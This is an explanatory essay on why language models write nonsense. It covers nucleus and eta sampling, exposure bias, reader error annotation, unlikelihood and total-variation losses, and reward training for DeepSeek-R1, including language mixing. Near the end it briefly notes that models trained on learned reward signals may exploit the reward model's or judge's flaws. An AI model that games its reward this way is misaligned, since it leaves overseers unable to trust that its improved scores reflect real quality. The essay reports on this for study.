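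Truncation helps, but it also reduces the range of texts a model can write. If nucleus sampling removed exactly 5 per cent of the probability at every step, it could produce only about one in 28,500 of the 200-token texts that full sampling would produce, because the rest contain at least one removed token. Most human texts would be impossible to produce for the same reason.

The last column of the table reflects this loss of coverage. For each method, 20 people rated how typical each of 200 passages seemed. A classifier then used these ratings and the model's probabilities to try to distinguish human from generated text. The harder this was, the higher the score. Both forms of truncation at first scored almost zero, even though people preferred their output, because any text containing a forbidden token had to be human. To get useful scores, Holtzman and colleagues mixed 10 per cent of the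 original probabilities back in. The 0.97 is therefore evidence that nucleus sampling balances validity and coverage well, but it doesn't measure how often the output makes sense.

Training on meaningful sentences doesn't always yield a model that writes only meaningful sentences. In one example about stranded whales, full sampling produced an invented species called the "umidauda". Nucleus sampling produced only real words, but the text mixed up whales with birds and went on to discuss petrels. Holtzman's doctoral dissertation, *Interpretation Errors* (2023), attributes degeneration to treating probability as correctness. In his view, models already do quite well at what people trained them to do, but those people often misunderstand what that was.

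### What a cut-off can guarantee

Hewitt and colleagues describe truncation as "desmoothing", an attempt to undo the spread of probability that log loss encourages and recover the words that people might use next. By that standard, nucleus sampling often removes too many words. After "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 excludes every other surname. It also excludes "was" after "My name".

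Their alternative, eta sampling, removes a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to the context. The threshold is the smaller of two numbers:

- a fixed value, typically about 0.0009
- about 0.03 × exp(−entropy), where the entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are

If 2,000 words are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.0005. The fixed value alone would remove them all. But exp(−entropy) is also 0.0005 here, so the second number is 0.000015, and all 2,000 words remain possible choices. In tests, people found long documents written this way more plausible than those from earlier methods.

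If a fifth of the model's probability were spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, this would add four in a million to each token's probability. The threshold of 0.0009 is more than 200 times as high, which would be unnecessary if even smoothing were the only problem. But words that suit the topic, such as "medication" in the sentence about the cure, get much more than an even share.

Finlayson and colleagues proved when a threshold lets through only tokens that are possible in real text. Their argument is short. Suppose that a model never gives any token less than 99 per cent of its true probability. The possible tokens have true probabilities that add up to 1, so the model gives them at least 0.99 in total. At most 0.01 is left for impossible ones. Any token with a probability above 1 per cent must therefore be possible. In general, if the model's log-probability for a token is never more than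 δ below the true one, a safe threshold is

1 − exp(−δ)

Sampling with a safe threshold, which excludes every token that people could not write next, comes close to justifying the claim that models write only meaningful sentences. If every token is possible after the ones before it, people could write the whole text. So if people wrote only meaningful sentences, the model would too, even though its softmax gives every token some probability.

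A threshold of 0.0009 is safe in this way only if the model gives every token, in every context, at least 99.91 per cent of its true probability. Real models are unlikely to be that accurate about rare words. If we require only 90 per cent, the safe threshold rises to 10 per cent, which would forbid most of what people write. A lower threshold may still work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why. "Possible" is also a weaker standard than "meaningful", because people sometimes write nonsense.

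Finlayson and colleagues recognise the problem shown by pairs like "guest" and "medication", and suggest a way to avoid it for one source of error. A network summarises the context in far fewer numbers than there are tokens in its vocabulary, then computes every token's score from this summary, so it can produce only a small fraction of all possible probability distributions. When the true distribution isn't among them, a well-trained network gives whichever of them has the lowest loss.

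This makes some of the network's errors traceable. If no distribution that rules out a given token would have led the network to the same output, the token must be possible, however low its probability. Their experimental method combines this test with a threshold. After the word "Taylor", it kept many plausible continuations of low probability and rejected some implausible ones to which GPT-2 XL had assigned higher probabilities. In pilot studies it beat the corresponding threshold method, but only at settings close to greedy decoding. It can't correct errors that have other causes, such as a bias toward words that fit the topic.

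### Does one odd word lead to another?

A language model is trained on human text, but when it generates, it has to continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Many have assumed that it makes errors accumulate, and some evidence suggests it does.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how hard it is for a model to predict the next word as its own text gets longer. For GPT-2, the difficulty was equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely words on real text, and 61.2 in its own long samples. The figure also rose for three other networks, though for one it rose only from 28.1 to 34.7.

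A text that changes the subject every few lines is hard to predict even if each sentence makes sense, so greater uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean nonsense. But it does mean that long samples differ from human writing in a way that doesn't show up in the average training loss. Braverman and colleagues also prove that a correction can remove the drift without raising the loss. In practice they used a simplified version, which makes a word less likely if it would leave the following word unusually hard to predict. On an older recurrent network, this lowered the figure for generated text by about 20. Log loss therefore doesn't reward the drift, but it penalizes it only weakly, as it does nonsense in general.

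He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, more directly tested the assumption that errors accumulate. They trained a network on Wikipedia articles and had it continue four kinds of text: real articles, its own output, real articles with the words shuffled, and words chosen at random. If errors accumulate, the network should write much better after real text than after its own output. They used full sampling because truncation would have improved the network's own output and hidden this difference.

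In one example, the article is about an air vice marshal named Frank Headlam. After 100 words of the real article, the network wrote about a promotion to squadron leader. After 100 words of its own, it wrote that he was appointed chief flying instructor at "Moth City", where he flew both jets and Japanese fighters. After shuffled words, it produced a readable passage about a wing commander replacing Headlam. Even after random words, it recovered some grammar and wrote about an official who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot".

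Measurements by He and colleagues support this. They scored the continuations by how many short word sequences each shared with real articles. Continuations of real text and of the network's own text differed in score by no more than 0.3 per cent, and the gap didn't grow as the opening lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Continuations of real text scored 6 to 10 per cent higher than continuations of shuffled text. The network recovered further when some normal text came between the shuffled words and the part being scored. He and colleagues conclude that exposure bias does some harm but that researchers may have overestimated it.

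This is good evidence that such networks don't collapse as the 5-gram model did. It is weaker evidence that they stay coherent because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, the score doesn't measure whether a continuation is consistent with the text before it. A passage that contradicts its own opening can share just as many word sequences with Wikipedia as one that doesn't. If the network built fluently on an earlier mistake, as models seemed inclined to do with the girl who had a beak, the score would barely change.

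Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They treat text generation as imitating an expert and find that errors accumulate and lower the quality of the text, and that perplexity does not capture this accumulation. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A network can return to correct grammar and a consistent style within a few words while the story remains incoherent. Readers would notice that, so it makes sense to ask them.

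### What readers mark

Most evaluations ask people for an overall score, which doesn't show what went wrong. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, had people mark the exact words at fault. They took the first sentences of news articles from January 2020 and had four models write the next 80 to 145 tokens. The models were two sizes of GPT-2, the news-trained Grover, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. They included the real continuations for comparison. Ten trained readers marked each paragraph without knowing who or what had written it. In all, they marked more than 41,000 passages in about 1,300 paragraphs.

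The scheme, called Scarecrow, has eight error types, plus two labels for passages that need specialist knowledge or a web search to judge. The table gives examples and the average number of marks per reader per GPT-3 paragraph, calculated from a sample of the annotations. GPT-3 wrote the paragraphs using nucleus sampling with p = 0.96.

| Error type | Example | Marks per reader per paragraph |
|---|---|---|
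| Off-Prompt | An opening about dogs leads to a text about dentists | 0.33 |
| Grammar and Usage | Cats feel "emoticons" | 0.25 |
| Redundant | Merchants fear poor service or bad service | 0.23 |
| Incoherent | A mother draws a map on her children's cheese toast | 0.19 |
| Self-Contradiction | A company plans layoffs but no cut in hours worked | 0.12 |
| Commonsense | Somebody made a dress at a spa | 0.08 |
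| Encyclopedic | Justin Trudeau is prime minister of Japan | 0.03 |
| Bad Math | £1,000 converts to $18,868 | 0.02 |

Incoherence and self-contradiction are the error types closest to the kind of nonsense this question is about, and readers made about one such mark for every three readings. Only some Off-Prompt errors are nonsense, since a paragraph about dentists may make sense by itself. The scheme has no separate type for category mistakes. The sentence about cats that feel emoticons would be one, but it is classed as a grammar error because the writer probably meant "emotions".

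Many of these faults are in how sentences or clauses fit together. In one GPT-3 paragraph about a rumoured Apple car, the company hires 1,200 engineers, builds a testing track for its in-car software, develops a Lincoln Navigator and recruits the head of product design from a fashion house. Each clause is grammatical, and several could be true of some company, but together they don't describe a plausible car project.

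Larger models made fewer incoherent statements and fewer mistakes of common sense. But GPT-3 was no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter models at staying on the subject, partly because it sometimes elaborated on the opening instead of continuing the article. The smallest GPT-2 contradicted itself less often than larger models, but Dou and colleagues put this down to its incoherence, since a text must say something comprehensible before it can contradict itself.

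The sampling method mattered as much as the model. When GPT-3 always chose its most probable token, readers marked more errors in its text than in GPT-2 XL's, mainly because GPT-3 repeated itself. Dou and colleagues then added a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the token appears. This change alone made the worst method the best, and readers marked about as few errors as in the human articles.

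Without the penalty, more randomness brought more changes of subject but less repetition. Less randomness was better in every respect when the penalty was on. This suggests that much of GPT-3's nonsense came from drawing improbable tokens, and that its most probable tokens usually made sense once the penalty stopped the loops. That doesn't hold for every model, since the small network that compared ice cream with ice cream did so at temperature zero.

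The apparent tie with human writers needs correcting, though. One of the researchers checked 160 of the marks by hand, half on the best GPT-3 paragraphs and half on the human ones. After weighting by error type, they estimated that 48 per cent of the marks on GPT-3's text pointed to real errors, compared with 9 per cent for the human text. If the number of marks was about equal, GPT-3 made roughly five times as many real errors. Readers also overlooked a lot. A second reader agreed on only about half of the words that at least one of the ten marked as incoherent, so when nonsense is rare, a simple count of marks mostly reflects how readers judge the text.

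Two studies of how clauses connect found similar faults. A word such as "because" or "although" shows how one clause relates to the next, and if it is wrong, the sentence doesn't make sense even when both clauses do. *Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2* (2020) compared these connecting words with the relations that human annotators saw between the clauses. The standard GPT-2 had used a fitting word in 75 per cent of cases where at least three annotators agreed on the relation, and in 93 per cent where all five agreed. The remaining mistakes are small examples of the "GPT swerve", although some of those behind the 75 per cent figure are cases where more than one relation is reasonable.

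*A Novel Corpus of Discourse Structure in Humans and Computers* (2021) compared documents by GPT-3 and Grover with human ones. GPT-3 wrote fewer incoherent connections than Grover. But for certain types of connection, such as thwarted expectations introduced by "although" or "but", readers rated up to half the examples incoherent. The models stated causes and effects an average of 1.5 times per document, compared with 3.56 for people. A model that leaves out such connections has fewer chances to get them wrong, so counting only errors would make it look more coherent than it is.

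These results describe older models, from 2019 and 2020. None of the annotation studies estimates how likely a sentence or a whole text is to be meaningless. To estimate that, readers would have to judge every sentence under full sampling and agree on what separates an odd sentence from a meaningless one.

Newer models can fail in ways that are harder to spot. *Writing That is Language Now?* (2025), a blog post by someone who closely read 118 machine-written documents on cannabis in 2020, describes the difference. In 2020 a reader could often identify GPT-2 from one sentence, such as a claim that police have a "marijuana alley" where customers find sprayers and pagers. In 2025, a model-written paper that the post calls nonsense ranked in the top 17 per cent of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Two reviewers gave it 8 out of 10, while a third objected that it seemed technically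 sophisticated but had no real substance. The organisers later rejected the paper.

That is one paper, and the uproar over it doesn't show how common such papers are. But it is a useful warning about measurement, because neither minimal pairs nor a quick reading of single paragraphs will catch the problem when each sentence makes sense but the argument as a whole doesn't.

### Asking for nonsense on purpose

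By early 2023, ChatGPT could write a coherent story that was deliberately absurd. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi asked it how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier. In the reply, a telepathic ant colony weaves a ship out of twigs, studies the carrier for weak spots and attacks with miniature torpedoes. ChatGPT added a note at the end that no ant could really do this.

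Getting ChatGPT to write nonsense was harder. Piantadosi first asked it why "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is interesting, and it answered that the sentence is grammatically correct but semantically meaningless. He then asked for ten other sentences like it. The first was "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly", which is a fair attempt, since clouds don't dream. The others included blue unicorns jumping, yellow lions roaring, and black kangaroos and brown rabbits hopping. All ten follow Chomsky's pattern of two adjectives, a noun, a verb and an adverb, but the other nine describe animals in unusual colours doing what such animals do.

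Piantadosi calls this a weakness and suggests that it probably arises because meaningless language is rare in the training data. This is nearly the reverse of Summers-Stay's complaint, since it implies that a model trained mostly on meaningful text has trouble writing anything else. Both could be partly right, because a single unlucky or badly estimated word can produce nonsense by accident, but to write nonsense on request, a model has to make many unlikely combinations of words likely while keeping the grammar intact.

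In *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)*, Milway objects that people rarely encounter meaningless language either, yet can produce it at will. If rarity alone explained ChatGPT's difficulty, people should have it too. He concludes that ChatGPT doesn't behave like a human speaker here, and counts this against the view that language models have refuted Chomsky's idea that syntax is independent of meaning.

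The objection is fair about rarity. A person can follow the instruction by deliberately combining words that don't fit, and that takes a grasp of what fits. But the test can't establish that ChatGPT lacked this ability. The request was for sentences "like this", not for meaningless ones, and the replies do match Chomsky's sentence in structure. Piantadosi notes that the phrase is ambiguous and counts the structural match as a success. Asking for ten grammatical sentences that make no sense would have been a better test. He also reports only the first response, so another attempt might have gone differently.

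The result also doesn't isolate the effect of next-token prediction, because ChatGPT was tuned using human ratings, and the raters may well have preferred sentences about cheerful rabbits to sentences about incomprehensible ideas. Milway adds that nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the experiment properly, because the company doesn't publish its models and had since moved ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

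## What happens when the training objective is changed

The cleanest test of whether the training objective matters is to change the loss and keep the training text and network design the same. Several groups have come close to this, and the altered loss usually improved the generated text. But they measured repetition, contradiction or resemblance to human writing, and none counted meaningless sentences.

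### A penalty for unwanted words

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, add a second term to the log loss. At each position, the experimenter supplies a list of unwanted tokens, and the loss becomes:

loss = −log(probability of the token that occurred) − α × sum of log(1 − probability of each unwanted token)

The added term is close to zero when the model gives the unwanted tokens almost no probability, and it grows without limit as the probability of any of them approaches 1. The number α sets the term's strength.

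Log loss already lowers the score of every token that didn't occur, so the new term mainly changes how that reduction is divided among them. Suppose a model has read "Arguments carry", the next word is "weight", and the experimenter has listed "gravel" as unwanted. With α set to 1, the gradients are as follows (a positive gradient lowers a token's score).

| Token | Probability | Gradient from log loss | Gradient with the penalty |
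|---|---|---|---|
| weight | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| conviction | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| gravel | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Log loss alone pushes down the sensible word "conviction" almost as hard as the nonsensical "gravel". Adding the penalty doubles the push on "gravel" and cuts the push on "conviction" to a third. The push still weakens as a token's probability falls, so no probability ever reaches zero.

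More importantly, log loss is computed only on texts in the corpus, whereas an experimenter can apply the penalty to any text, including one the model has just written. Marking "Arguments carry gravel" as bad would supply the information that the corpus of arguments and lorries lacks. But the penalty can't make up for a weak model. A model that predicts each word from the previous word alone could not make "gravel" rarer after "Arguments carry" without also making it rarer after "Lorries carry".

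Welleck and colleagues used the penalty against repetition, which a program can detect. One version penalized the model for predicting any word that had already appeared in the passage, unless that word really did come next. In the other, the model continued a passage, and the penalty applied to every word that was part of a repeated phrase. They trained a 16-layer network on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, then had it continue 50-word openings for 100 words, always choosing the most probable next word.

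| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity on real text |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| With a penalty on earlier words | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| With a penalty on the model's own repeats | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| With both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human writing | 0.6% | – |

The models share their articles and network design, so comparing them comes close to testing whether the objective causes the loops, although the models penalised for their own repeats had up to 1,500 extra training steps. Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective "itself is at fault", but the perplexities suggest a milder conclusion. The model penalised only for its own repeats predicts real text slightly better than the original, so log loss didn't favour the loops, but it barely distinguished a model that loops from one that mostly doesn't.

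The penalty's effect also depends on the sampling method. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the model trained on log loss alone repeated only 1.5 per cent of its four-word sequences. The model trained with both penalties repeated 0.07 per cent, which is less than people do. A penalty can also reduce repetition without targeting repeated words. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random tenth of the words the model wrote, repetition on a separate set of articles fell from 42.9 to 25.3 per cent.

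A model that repeats itself less doesn't always make more sense. Given an opening about damaged starboard engines and an imminent crash, the original model has somebody say "We're going to crash" again and again, which is repetitive but on topic. The model trained with both penalties moves on to an admiral ordering two battlecruisers to turn away. Readers still found the penalised model's text more natural in 41 of 50 comparisons when both models used beam search. When the original used nucleus sampling instead, the penalised model's lead among crowdworkers fell to 47 to 33, which could be due to chance, although specialists in language processing preferred it by 30 to 6.

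### Penalising contradictions

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) used a later version of this method to penalise replies that contradict an earlier remark. They started with a network trained first on some 2.2 billion examples from Reddit and then on conversations between people with assigned personalities. *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* recommended this version as a remedy for GPT-2's lapses.

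That network often gave contradictions a higher probability than other replies. After a speaker said they don't like running, it rated "I love running" more probable than "I despise running". On average, its perplexity was 12.5 for contradictory replies and 36.7 for neutral ones, and it rated the neutral reply more probable in only 18 per cent of pairs. Li and colleagues think this is partly because a contradiction tends to repeat many words from the statement it contradicts. Relatedness may have caused the error here, as it did in the models that rated "medication" more probable than "guest".

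They then trained the network further on labelled pairs of remarks, using log loss for the consistent pairs and the penalty for about 110,000 contradictory ones. The perplexity of contradictory replies rose to 248.9, and the network now preferred the neutral reply in 78 per cent of pairs. When the network was given whole conversations, that share improved less, from 37 to 70 per cent. Its perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only slightly, from 11.4 to 11.9.

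So the remedy worked on a fault much like the one Summers-Stay described. But the test compares replies that the researchers supplied and doesn't count contradictions in what the network writes. The original network also never saw the labelled pairs, consistent or contradictory, so the experiment changed the data as well as the loss. A fairer comparison would have trained a second network on the consistent pairs alone. Some of the improvement may be due to the people who labelled which remarks conflict.

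### Which bad examples help

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) controlled the number of good and bad examples separately. They trained one version of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another version on wrong answers. To choose an answer, they scored each option by its log-probability under the first version minus its log-probability under the second. An option scores well if it is likely under the first version and unlikely under the second.

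Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, got 60 per cent right on a school science test before any of this training. Training on correct answers raised this to 66 per cent, and adding the version trained on wrong answers raised it to 81 per cent. Most of the benefit came early, with nearly 15 percentage points added by going from 64 wrong answers to 128, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average.

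They also compared different kinds of wrong answer to questions such as "Which substance is a compound?", where the correct answer is table salt.

- "Salt water" is a near miss, taken from the same question.
- "Reduce the energy requirements" is a wrong answer to a different science question.
- "Is playing the piano" comes from an unrelated test.

Near misses helped most, but even the unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70 per cent, more than training on correct answers alone. Part of this gain may come from subtracting one version's score from the other's. A phrase that is likely after any question scores highly under both versions, so the subtraction removes an advantage that has nothing to do with the question.

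The changes in probability are more relevant to nonsense. Training on correct answers alone made unrelated text less likely but hardly lowered the probability of near misses. If this holds more widely, ordinary training already discourages the crudest nonsense, and negative examples are most useful against errors that fit the topic. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on the same idea by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then using those answers as training material.

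Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the model must already have contained the information needed to answer correctly. On this view, the bad examples change how the model uses that information. This would be consistent with a network being able to represent a rule about who makes discoveries while its predictions follow other cues. But the wrong answers are false rather than meaningless, and the paired versions can't easily generate text, so the experiment doesn't show what such a model would write.

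### Asking the model to cover less

A different approach leaves the training texts unlabelled and changes how the loss measures the distance between the model and human writing. One such measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between a text's probability under human writing and its probability under the model. If people never write nonsense, the model's nonsense rate can't exceed this distance, however long the texts are.

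Total variation distance, unlike log loss, penalises leaving out sentences and adding new ones equally. In the corpus of arguments and lorries, the model that predicts each word only from the previous one writes nonsense a quarter of the time, while a model that always writes "Arguments carry weight" never does. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from the corpus, but only the second has infinite log loss. Total variation therefore removes the bias towards coverage without favouring meaningful sentences.

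Nobody can calculate this distance for English, because that would require the true probability of every text. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, derive a practical substitute in which each token's log loss counts in proportion to a weight:

weight = p / (γ + (1 − γ) × p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 every weight is 1, which gives ordinary log loss. At γ = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.91, but one with probability 0.001 has a weight of only 0.01. The model therefore learns little from words it gave a low probability. This helps if those words are mistakes in the data, but equally improbable words in an original phrase get the same low weight.

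Ji and colleagues tested this on text with known probabilities by generating all their data from a small network that had learned to write image captions. They trained two new networks of the same design on 10,000 of its captions, one with log loss and one with the weighted loss. They then sampled captions from both without truncation and used the source network to measure how improbable those captions were. The perplexity was 31.64 for the log-loss network's captions and 26.91 for the weighted-loss network's, so the weighted loss produced text more like the source's. It didn't reduce coverage, since both new networks predicted unseen captions about equally well.

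The weighted loss also reduced the extra error that arises when a network continues its own text instead of real text. On Arora and colleagues' measure of this exposure bias, the log-loss network scored 40.1 per cent and the weighted-loss network 8.6 per cent. Because the two networks had the same design and training data, this is some of the best evidence that the loss itself affects how well a model writes.

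Ji and colleagues also trained an existing model to write stories from titles, using several losses. The table includes Mauve, a measure of how closely the output as a whole resembles human writing.

| Training | Mauve (higher is better) | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 56.4 | 10.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 59.4 | 10.1% |
| Weighted loss | 64.6 | 9.7% |
| Log loss without the most surprising texts | 45.4 | 13.4% |
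| GOLD, a form of reinforcement learning | 15.4 | 28.2% |

The best setting for γ was about 0.00001. At that setting, a token with a probability of 0.001 keeps 99 per cent of its weight, and only tokens with a probability below about 0.00001 lose more than half. Quality dropped quickly as γ approached 1. So the best loss for stories was very close to log loss and differed mainly in how it treated extremely surprising words.

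The last two rows show what can go wrong when a loss requires less coverage. Discarding the most surprising texts removed the longer stories, and the model then wrote stories that were too short. The model trained with GOLD concentrated on a few kinds of output and repeated itself heavily. Unlikelihood training improved the stories slightly but did worse than log loss at translation and summarising, so a penalty that reduces loops isn't a general improvement.

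### Training against a detector

Total variation distance is also the advantage of the best possible detector at telling the model's texts from human ones. This suggests training a model directly against a detector. In a generative adversarial network, one network (the writer) learns to produce text that fools a second (the detector), while the detector learns to tell that text from real examples. If the writer produced noticeable nonsense, the detector could learn to spot it, and the writer would have to avoid it to succeed.

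Training a generator to fool a detector works better for images than for text. The generator can adjust a pixel slightly to change the detector's score, but it has to output either "weight" or "gravel", with nothing in between, so the gradient can't pass back through the choice of word. One solution is to use the detector's score for the finished text as a reward. However, Ji and colleagues point out that rewards for whole sequences are sparse and vary a lot from one sample to the next, whereas log loss gives feedback on every token.

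Adversarial training also offers less than it seems to. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues proved that minimising log loss already works towards output that no detector can recognise as machine-written, at least when the network is flexible enough, and it needs no second network. These difficulties probably explain why adversarial training didn't replace likelihood training for text.

### Rewards for whole replies

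Preference training also scores finished texts, but by how much readers like them rather than by how closely they resemble human writing. A network called a reward model learns to predict readers' choices and scores each reply as a whole. It can therefore give a low score to a reply whose sentences make sense separately but not together, which is hard to do with a penalty on single words.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one such system in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 replies, and training compares every reply with the group:

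advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 replies score 1 point and the rest score 0, each successful reply has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the successful replies and lowers the probability of every token in the others. Like the learner in the theorem about an invalidity oracle, the model gets feedback on its own output, but only on the qualities that the reward measures.

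Text that readers prefer isn't necessarily true or coherent. DeepSeek's scores for three versions of its model show that a model can do much better on one of these qualities than on another. R1-Zero learned only from rewards for solving problems, Dev1 learned from a few thousand readable examples, and R1 went through several further stages that included preference training.

| Version | Preferred replies (AlpacaEval) | Competition maths (AIME) | Factual questions (SimpleQA) |
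|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 24.7% | 77.9% | 30.3% |
| R1-Dev1 | 50.1% | 59.0% | 17.8% |
| R1 | 87.6% | 79.8% | 30.1% |

Judges preferred Dev1's replies about twice as often as R1-Zero's, although Dev1 solved fewer problems and got fewer facts right. R1 was no better than R1-Zero on factual questions, but judges preferred its replies far more often. Some of that preference may be for coherence, but it could equally be for tone, layout or following instructions, and none of the three tests separates these.

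There is less direct evidence on coherence. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, report that DeepSeek's base model tended to ramble about irrelevant things and often failed to stop. They do not report this of the post-trained version, but it had learned from both selected examples and human preferences, so either could explain the improvement. DeepSeek found that high temperatures led to incoherent text in R1's last stage of training, and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7. By then the model had gone through two rounds of imitation and one of rewards. This suggests that post-training can leave nonsense among a model's less probable tokens, which would fit Kauf and colleagues' finding that tuned models distinguish sense from nonsense no better than base models.

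A reward model can also be wrong. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because a language model trained on them for longer may learn to exploit their flaws instead of writing better replies.

### Rewards for the right answer only

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by giving a base model problems in maths, coding and logic. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required layout. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning made sense to a reader. Over 10,400 steps, the model's score on competition maths rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning was often hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same response.

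DeepSeek took several steps to make R1-Zero's successor readable. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the successor's training examples included reasoning by R1-Zero that DeepSeek had filtered and human annotators had corrected. DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance. The model's output was still sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read", so DeepSeek removed reasoning with mixed languages or long paragraphs before using the output for further training.

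One explanation is that a base model writes readable text because it learned to predict readable text. A reward for correct answers doesn't require the text to stay readable, so the model's style can drift. R1-Zero's training included a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the drift but did not keep the model close to its original style.

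Li and colleagues tracked language mixing through the training of several models by giving them maths problems in Chinese. The table shows the share of problems on which each model switched between Chinese and English at least once.

| Stage of training | Qwen family | DeepSeek family |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.8% | 32.2% |
| After selected examples and preference training | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| After rewards for correct answers | 77.4% (QwQ-32B-Preview) | 10.9% (R1-Zero) |
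| Later model with such rewards | 29.2% (QwQ-32B) | 27.1% (R1) |

The Qwen figures suggest that rewards for correct answers greatly increase mixing. The DeepSeek figures are less clear, because R1-Zero switched less often than R1, the reverse of what DeepSeek reports. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the most probable token. They also discount the 32.2 per cent figure because the base model rambled.

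The first two rows also give some reason to doubt that likelihood training keeps text readable. Both base models were trained only to predict text, and both mixed languages more than their post-trained versions did. DeepSeek suspects that R1-Zero mixed languages because its base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text. R1-Zero also skipped the usual training on selected examples, which are mostly in one language. That step normally uses log loss too, so the choice of text may matter more here than the choice of loss.

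Another possibility is that mixing languages helps. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from using English on Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on a standard maths test but rose on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. They also found that a smaller model mixed languages more as training went on, and that its mixed responses did better than its other responses to the same question, so the reward would have favoured them. *x1* (2026) found only a slight advantage for increased mixing. The net benefit was 0.26 per cent on one maths test and 0.85 per cent on another, compared with 0.21 and 0.11 per cent for decreased mixing.

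The choice of language can also change as a side effect of training. In an experiment in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), a model first learned to behave differently depending on whether it reasoned in English or Chinese. Later rewards did not depend on the language, but how often the model used each one still changed. If one language happens to coincide with better answers, training can favour it whether or not the language itself helps.

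Mixing languages doesn't make text meaningless. Many of the switches that Li and colleagues found are technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity" in a Chinese sentence, or stock phrases such as "wait a minute", which someone who reads both languages can follow easily. R1-Zero's poorly readable output may include incoherent passages, but DeepSeek gives no count of them. To test whether likelihood had been preventing such passages, somebody would have to repeat the training with a strong, fixed penalty for departing from the base model and compare how much of the reasoning makes sense.

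Rewards can also protect readability when a program can measure it. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) multiplied the reward by a term for the language and script of the reasoning, and two models then learned to reason in Cantonese. The larger model's average score had dropped earlier in training, but it recovered to within 1.2 points of the score of an earlier version that did not reason in Cantonese. A program can easily check whether text is in Cantonese, but a human or a model has to judge whether it makes sense. DeepSeek warns that a model judge becomes easier to exploit as training continues.
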